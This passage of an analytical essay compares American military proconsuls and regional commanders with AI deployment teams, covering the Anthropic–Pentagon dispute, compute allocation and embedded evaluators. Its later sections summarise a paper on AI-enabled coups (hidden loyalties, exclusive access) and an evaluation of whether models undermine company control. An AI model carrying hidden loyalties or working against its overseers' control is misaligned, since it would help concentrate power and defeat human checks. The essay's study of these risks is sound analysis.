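MacArthur is the hardest to judge. While running the occupation of Japan, he ignored almost everything Washington told him, but he kept the country calm and friendly to the United States. Lord considers him dangerous because of his politics at home. MacArthur more than once used the prospect of running for president for the opposition party to intimidate the president he served and win more freedom. Under Feaver's theory, his popularity made him hard to punish, though Truman eventually fired him in 1951.

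The proconsuls Lord rates worst were civilians. He singles out Bremer and Henry Cabot Lodge, an ambassador to South Vietnam in the 1960s. Bremer barred members of Saddam Hussein's party from government jobs and disbanded the Iraqi army, and Lord thinks both decisions were mistakes. Bremer also alienated the head of Central Command and other American officials he needed. Lord concludes that good officers learn civilian tasks more easily than civilians learn military ones.

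That conclusion rests on very few people in very different situations. Clay and MacArthur governed countries that had surrendered completely, while Lodge was in the middle of a war and Bremer faced a growing insurgency. A general might have done no better than Lodge or Bremer. Lord also judged his proconsuls partly by outcomes. Clay was right to resist cautious superiors over Berlin, but a rule allowing generals to do so would also have helped MacArthur, who wanted to widen the war in Korea.

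In his final chapter, *American Lessons* (Lord, 2012), Lord also acknowledges that he concentrated on the people and episodes where proconsuls were most independent, and did not try to weigh their overall contribution against Washington's. His cases therefore show that a proconsul can change the course of events, but not how often this happens.

Lord argues more convincingly that proconsuls are still possible despite modern conditions such as fast communications. Britain's most independent-minded colonial governors generally served after the telegraph had cut the time for a message from weeks to hours. Lord quotes a historian's explanation that London found it hard to override prestigious officials with detailed local knowledge. An American commander who moves on after three years has less time to acquire that knowledge, though the command's staff may have it.

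Lord also doubts that bureaucracy keeps such officials under control. Senior people in Washington have little time for any one problem, and they rarely fire generals. Their decisions often remain open to challenge, especially when officials can appeal to Congress. This supports the vacuum explanation, but in Lord's version the vacuum comes from a lack of attention by the president and the cabinet, rather than from the shortage of diplomats that Priest and Butler describe.

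Lord thinks generals have mostly done well as proconsuls, but he does not want to keep the regional commands as they are. He calls them obsolete products of the Cold War and would move most of the regional organization under civilian and interagency leadership. He objects that dividing the world into regions makes it harder to manage American forces globally.

### Why Rome is a poor match

Rome created the office of proconsul in 327 BC, as Lord recounts in *Roman Origins* (2012). The consul Quintus Publilius Philo was besieging the city that is now Naples when his one-year term was about to end, so the popular assembly let him continue "in place of a consul", or *pro consule*, until the war was over.

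In *Commanders and Command in the Roman Republic and Early Empire*, Drogula (2015) argues that custom defined provincial command more than fixed law did, so the Romans could adapt it to new kinds of war. But this flexibility also made command easier to abuse. In the last century of the Republic, Pompey and Julius Caesar used their popularity in Rome to bend the rules of command to their own advantage.

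A commander in the late Roman Republic was normally a politician with a career to return to. A successful campaign could bring him money, fame and soldiers who looked to him for rewards. Caesar commanded in Gaul for most of a decade, and in 49 BC he marched his troops into Italy instead of giving them up.

American regional commanders have none of these advantages. Their terms are short, and the military services pay their troops. Retired generals sometimes enter politics, as Clark did when he sought the Democratic nomination for president in 2004, but by then they no longer command forces. MacArthur came closest to the Roman pattern because he had a command and a political following at the same time.

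Feaver's theory may not fit Rome either. According to *Agency Theory*, a paper on civil-military relations in Africa, Feaver doubts that the theory works where soldiers have no settled habit of accepting civilian rule and coups are a real danger. The paper's own view is more optimistic, but Feaver's doubt applies to the late Roman Republic, where a general who could march on the capital had little reason to fear dismissal.

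Roman proconsuls governed their provinces, while US regional commanders deal with independent governments that can refuse them. Lord rejects the idea of an American empire and uses the imperial vocabulary only for convenience. He notes that when France left NATO's military structure in the 1960s, the United States did not send the Sixth Fleet to bring it back.

Lord says that Augustus, the first Roman emperor, curbed the proconsuls by taking away their command of troops while letting them keep their title. In 2002 Rumsfeld did the reverse, taking away the US regional commanders' grand title but leaving them their forces. If Augustus was right that the danger lay in the command of troops, Rumsfeld's order was unlikely to make much difference.

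### Commanders without a region

The wider idea that people gain influence by using powerful capabilities should apply to functional commanders too, since they also employ forces. Few capabilities are more powerful than the nuclear weapons under Strategic Command. If using such capabilities were enough, foreign governments should be at least as eager to see the head of Strategic Command as the head of Southern Command.

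There is little sign that functional commanders have the same influence abroad as regional commanders. Kohn's claim about displaced ambassadors mentions only regional commanders, and nobody on Lord's main list is there for running a functional command. The difference largely disappears at home. Kohn wrote that under Clinton any service chief, regional commander or functional commander had enough political weight to veto a significant change in the basic structure of American defense. Service chiefs had this power even though they only prepare forces for others to use.

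The most likely reason for the difference abroad is that regional commanders have a territory and long-term relationships in it. The head of Transportation Command might need a country's airfield for a few months and then have no more business there. A regional commander deals with the same rulers year after year and can discuss exercises, weapons, bases and threats with them. On this view, using a capability brings influence over foreign governments mainly when the commander keeps dealing with them.

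There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. Priest traveled with four regional commanders and no functional ones, so functional commanders may have done diplomacy that she never saw. Civilians have also given regional commanders more diplomatic work, so delegation could explain the difference just as well as territory.

Commanders also differ in what they can offer other countries. A regional commander can offer a small country a patrol boat or a joint exercise, but the head of Strategic Command cannot offer it nuclear weapons. Special Operations Command has more to share, but its troops usually come under the regional commander once they are abroad, so its head, like a service chief, does not usually command them there.

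Admiral William Crowe is a more serious counterexample. As chairman of the Joint Chiefs in the 1980s, he had no region and commanded no forces, yet Kohn reports that he set up a personal channel to his Soviet counterpart, apparently without his civilian superiors' knowledge, to keep a misunderstanding from leading to war. This was closer to private diplomacy than most of what Priest saw on the commanders' trips.

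Service chiefs can also limit how presidents and commanders use force, even without leading troops in battle themselves. In the 1970s, according to Kohn, the Army's chief of staff redesigned its divisions to depend on reserve and National Guard units. Later presidents and commanders could not use the Army in a large war without calling up the reserves, which he thought would help maintain public support for the war.

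The regional commanders all have a region and the same legal powers, but Kohn thought they mattered more in some regions than in others. This is another reason to doubt that territory alone explains their influence. The Gulf's lack of a NATO-style alliance, which Zinni pointed out, may explain part of the difference.

Joint Forces Command offers a possible test because it lost its region in 2002 and became purely functional. If territory matters, its commander should have had fewer dealings with foreign governments afterward. Counting his meetings before and after the change would help show whether he did, although much of the region was ocean, with few governments to visit.

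## Whether teams that deploy AI could gain influence in the same way

AI companies employ some people to build models and others to deploy them, a division that loosely resembles the one Congress made between the military services and the combatant commands. This is only an analogy, and there is little direct evidence for it. Most of the public evidence is about the dealings of whole companies, and little is about the employees who deploy their models.

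An AI deployment team puts a developer's models to use rather than building them. Some teams run models inside the company and decide which colleagues can use an unreleased model and how much computing power each project gets. Any extra influence they gained would be over the company's research and plans. Others install and operate models for governments and other customers, and their influence would be over the customer. The industry calls team members who work closely with a customer forward-deployed engineers.

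In this analogy, the researchers who train a model are the service chief who prepares a brigade, and the deployment staff are the commander who uses it. If the wider idea is right, deployment staff should gain more influence than their job descriptions imply, and more than the researchers have. Regional commanders seemed to owe their influence to some mixture of presence, resources, relationships, delegated work and weak civilian counterparts, each of which could exist in AI too.

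### Engineers inside the Pentagon

An engineer who works beside officials every day can learn what they want before anyone writes it into a contract. Anthropic's work for the Defense Department is the best-documented example of this kind of presence. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) traces that work from a late 2024 partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company with large military contracts, to a 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million.

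Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department and that its rivals had been less aggressive in supplying forward-deployed engineers. Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only model the department had authorized for classified work, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026).

The relationship broke down after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael worried after hearing it that Claude might refuse to work during the next operation. Anthropic would not allow mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the department would not accept limits beyond those set by law. Trump then ordered the government to stop using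 Anthropic's products and gave the department six months to phase them out. In March the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran.

Being embedded made Anthropic slow to remove, but it did not let the company set the terms. In Ma's account, Michael did not describe any engineer swaying a decision. He feared that the model would refuse an instruction, and whether it would do so depends mostly on the researchers who train it and the executives who decide its permitted uses. This is a problem for the wider idea, because it leaves the builders with more power than the people on site. The episode does give the idea a little support. Anthropic had to ask Palantir how the military had used Anthropic's model, so Palantir, which was closer to the user, probably knew something that Anthropic did not.

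Having engineers on site would matter little if agencies that had them were no more likely to follow a supplier's advice than agencies using the same model remotely. The Pentagon's search for other suppliers is already evidence against lasting dependence. By May 2026 it had signed up eight companies for classified AI work, not including Anthropic, according to DefenseScoop (2026). That month The American Bazaar reported that the administration still wanted access to Mythos, Anthropic's powerful new model. If so, the model itself attracted the administration rather than the presence of Anthropic's staff, since the government had already told Anthropic to leave.

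### Computing power and money

Inside an AI developer, the closest equivalents to a commander's ships and aircraft are computing power and access to the best models. Both may be becoming more valuable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR described both figures as very uncertain.

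If the estimates are roughly right, researchers badly need the computing power that internal deployment staff hand out. Suppose executives fix the use of 90 percent of a company's computing power and let one manager distribute the rest. If 20 research teams each want an extra 1 percent, the manager can satisfy only ten of them, and all 20 have a reason to stay on good terms with the manager. But if executives set every team's share themselves, the manager only carries out their choices, and the parallel with regional commanders fails. METR's estimates do not show which arrangement is closer to how AI companies actually work.

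Engineers who deploy AI for customers have much less to offer than regional commanders do, even when the contracts are large. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $10 billion in 2025. The Pentagon also plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 on the Maven Smart System, which brings military data together and helps identify targets. Combatant commands have expanded their use of Maven, so engineers may now be among the people trying to influence regional commanders. But an engineer does not control the contract and can offer only things like a quick repair or a new feature. If officials are equally happy with whichever engineer the company sends, the influence belongs to the company.

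### Executives in uniform

Zinni's friendships with Gulf rulers took years and dozens of visits. An AI company could build similar relationships by having the same employees work with the same officials for a long time, or by getting its senior staff into government.

The Army has made the second option unusually easy. In June 2025 it created Detachment 201, an Army Reserve unit in which technology executives serve part-time as senior advisers and work on selected projects, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). MeriTalk named the first four: Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, who had left as OpenAI's chief research officer the previous November. All four became lieutenant colonels. The Army commissioned three more executives in June 2026,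 and the Navy planned to do the same, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*.

This is good evidence of access, because an executive whose company sells to the military can meet officers as a fellow officer. But it is weak evidence about deployment teams, because these are senior executives rather than the engineers who run the software, and McGrew had led research. The Army also invited them in, which is closer to delegation than to influence gained by using AI.

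Like arms manufacturers, AI companies can spend money to seek political influence without deploying anything. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that military contractors working on AI had notably increased such spending. Relationships formed through deployment would be easier to identify if an engineer changed employers and officials kept calling that engineer. If they called the engineer's replacement instead, personal ties would not explain much.

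### Who decides what the model may do

In AI, delegation might mean that a government lets a supplier decide how officials can use a model, or asks the supplier's staff to help write the rules.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026 did some of this. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the government would let the company build its own safeguards and would not force a model to perform a task it refused. OpenAI would also choose which models to deploy and where. These are real powers over a military customer, but Altman negotiated them for the company, and an engineer at the Pentagon would presumably apply rules that others had written.

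The terms soon changed under pressure that did not come from deployment staff in particular. Current and former employees publicly criticized the agreement, and more people than usual removed ChatGPT from their phones. According to the technology reporter Palazzolo, OpenAI then amended the contract to forbid domestic surveillance using commercially obtained data. Ma reported that a leading robotics engineer at OpenAI had resigned over the issue.

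Toh and Ayoub claim more broadly that technology executives are playing a larger part in shaping policy on buying, testing and overseeing the systems they sell. The Brennan Center, which published their report, campaigns for tighter limits on military AI. But if Toh and Ayoub are right, the government has given suppliers a say in judging their own work. The parallel with regional commanders would be weaker if deployment staff only carried out written instructions while government officials set the requirements and ran the tests.

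### Customers who cannot check the product

The AI equivalent of an understaffed embassy would be a customer without enough technical staff to judge what its supplier is doing.

Local governments are a plausible example. One interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of public-sector AI in Britain, described councils as "at the mercy of vendors". Microsoft had won more than £1 billion in contracts since 2018, nearly three times as much as Palantir in second place. American cities and counties have a similar problem. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), which examined 39 completed copies of a standard form on which suppliers describe their own AI systems, reports that hundreds of suppliers and more than 300 public bodies use the form. A buyer with no other source of information has to rely on the supplier's description.

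However, the British officials also complained that suppliers were slow to provide the features they asked for, so energetic engineers do not seem to have been influencing the council. The suppliers seem to have held the stronger position while paying these customers little attention, so a company can gain power from having a weak counterpart, even without a deployment team on site.

Canada's federal government looks less dependent on outside suppliers. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) found that departments had developed 43.3 percent of the systems on the government's public AI register themselves, compared with 38.1 percent from outside suppliers. However, only 42 of more than 200 departments and agencies appeared on the register, and these percentages count a small office tool the same as an important system.

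The Pentagon has far more expertise than a British council, but Toh and Ayoub report that it has sharply cut its central efforts to test major weapons systems. If agencies with strong technical staff deferred to suppliers as much as councils do, a lack of expertise would not explain the deference.

### The argument that exclusive access could enable a coup

The most alarming version of the argument is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discusses the paper in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

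The paper notes that anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who could refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work instead and remove this check. The paper describes three ways this might happen. Leaders could openly build AI systems loyal to themselves, someone could hide a loyalty in systems that others trust, or a few people could have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks and designing weapons. The paper therefore recommends sharing access to powerful systems among several independent groups and checking models for hidden loyalties.

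Exclusive access is the part most relevant to deployment teams, because internal staff may control who can use an unreleased model. OpenAI, for example, has agreed to let outside evaluators examine at least one model that it uses only internally. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for public release and said the model could exploit security flaws in every major operating system.

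There are several objections:

- Exclusive access may not last. A company that is months ahead today may have capable rivals before it can turn its lead into political power. The authors could reply that AI which speeds up AI research might widen the lead, and METR's estimate for Anthropic makes that reply harder to dismiss. But rivals can speed up too.
- A coup still needs control of weapons, buildings and communications, and people still run nearly all of these. The Pentagon did request $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, so the objection may weaken, although that sum includes a lot of hardware that is not AI.
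- Anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it to hand the power over afterward, with few people left to help if it did not.
- The danger comes mainly from whoever is in charge. A chief executive might be able to reserve a model for private use, but an engineer who tried it would need to get past managers, access controls and records of use.

The last objection matters most here. Even if the paper is entirely right about the concentration of power, it could still give little support to the idea that deployment staff are like regional commanders. It also describes something much more extreme than Zinni's influence, closer to Caesar marching into Italy.

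### How engineers differ from generals

Regional commanders hold a public office under statute and rotate out of it, whereas company staff work for executives, who can reassign or dismiss them without telling any legislature. A president cannot fire a company's engineers, though he or she can cancel its contract.

Some of these differences could make AI staff more powerful. An engineer has no fixed term, so one who stayed with an agency for ten years could outlast several of the officials supposedly in charge. The Senate does not confirm engineers, and voters have probably never heard of them. But an engineer who wanted an independent policy would depend on AI systems that could be shut off remotely. Washington could overrule commanders like Clark and Blair, but it could not disable their troops from a distance.

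An AI company can do roughly that when a model runs on computers it controls. OpenAI said it would limit its Pentagon deployment to the cloud, which should make it easier for executives in San Francisco to change or withdraw a model even if their staff in Washington disagree. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* describes this as a risk for governments, because a state that relies on a supplier's model also depends on the supplier's continued approval of how it uses the model.

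Deployment teams could gain less influence than military commanders because AI models can be copied. A brigade can be in only one place, but a company can run the same model for a thousand customers at once, so a deployment manager has less reason to ration the model than the computing power it needs. If the company gave a customer a copy to run on the customer's machines, the company would find it much harder to withdraw. The people operating that copy might then have real independence from headquarters, but many of them could be the customer's employees.

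### Evaluators with desks but no veto

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies, an arrangement that looks a little like an ambassador's separate reporting line.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had also promised employee-like access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* warned that Transluce would not get comparable access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted a critic pointing out that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for this kind of work yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

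The evaluators can publish, but with limits:

- **METR at Anthropic:** the company cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can remove confidential information. METR may disclose that it did.
- **Transluce at OpenAI:** OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
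- **Apollo at OpenAI:** OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

These limits did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in its first results, but they kept readers from checking much of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's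 July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An ambassador has less freedom to speak publicly than an evaluator but more authority. Gelbard could rearrange Blair's visit to Jakarta. An ambassador also has a legal right to information, while an evaluator gets only the access the company agrees to. Transluce can take a dispute to the safety committee of OpenAI's board, which is separate from the company's management, but it cannot order anyone to stop using a model.

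The companies can also narrow or end the arrangement. SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and noted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR's published disagreement partly answers the concern about social ties, but not the one about authority. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Apollo's head of research complained in December that OpenAI had reduced the scope of Apollo's work to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. If Apollo is right, OpenAI decided how much its reviewers could see, whereas a commander cannot lawfully limit what an ambassador sees.

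In practice, the evaluators' position is closer to that of a commander's political adviser than to an ambassador's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. The evaluators could answer that question perfectly without noticing that the manager who allocates computing power had gained a large say in the company's research.
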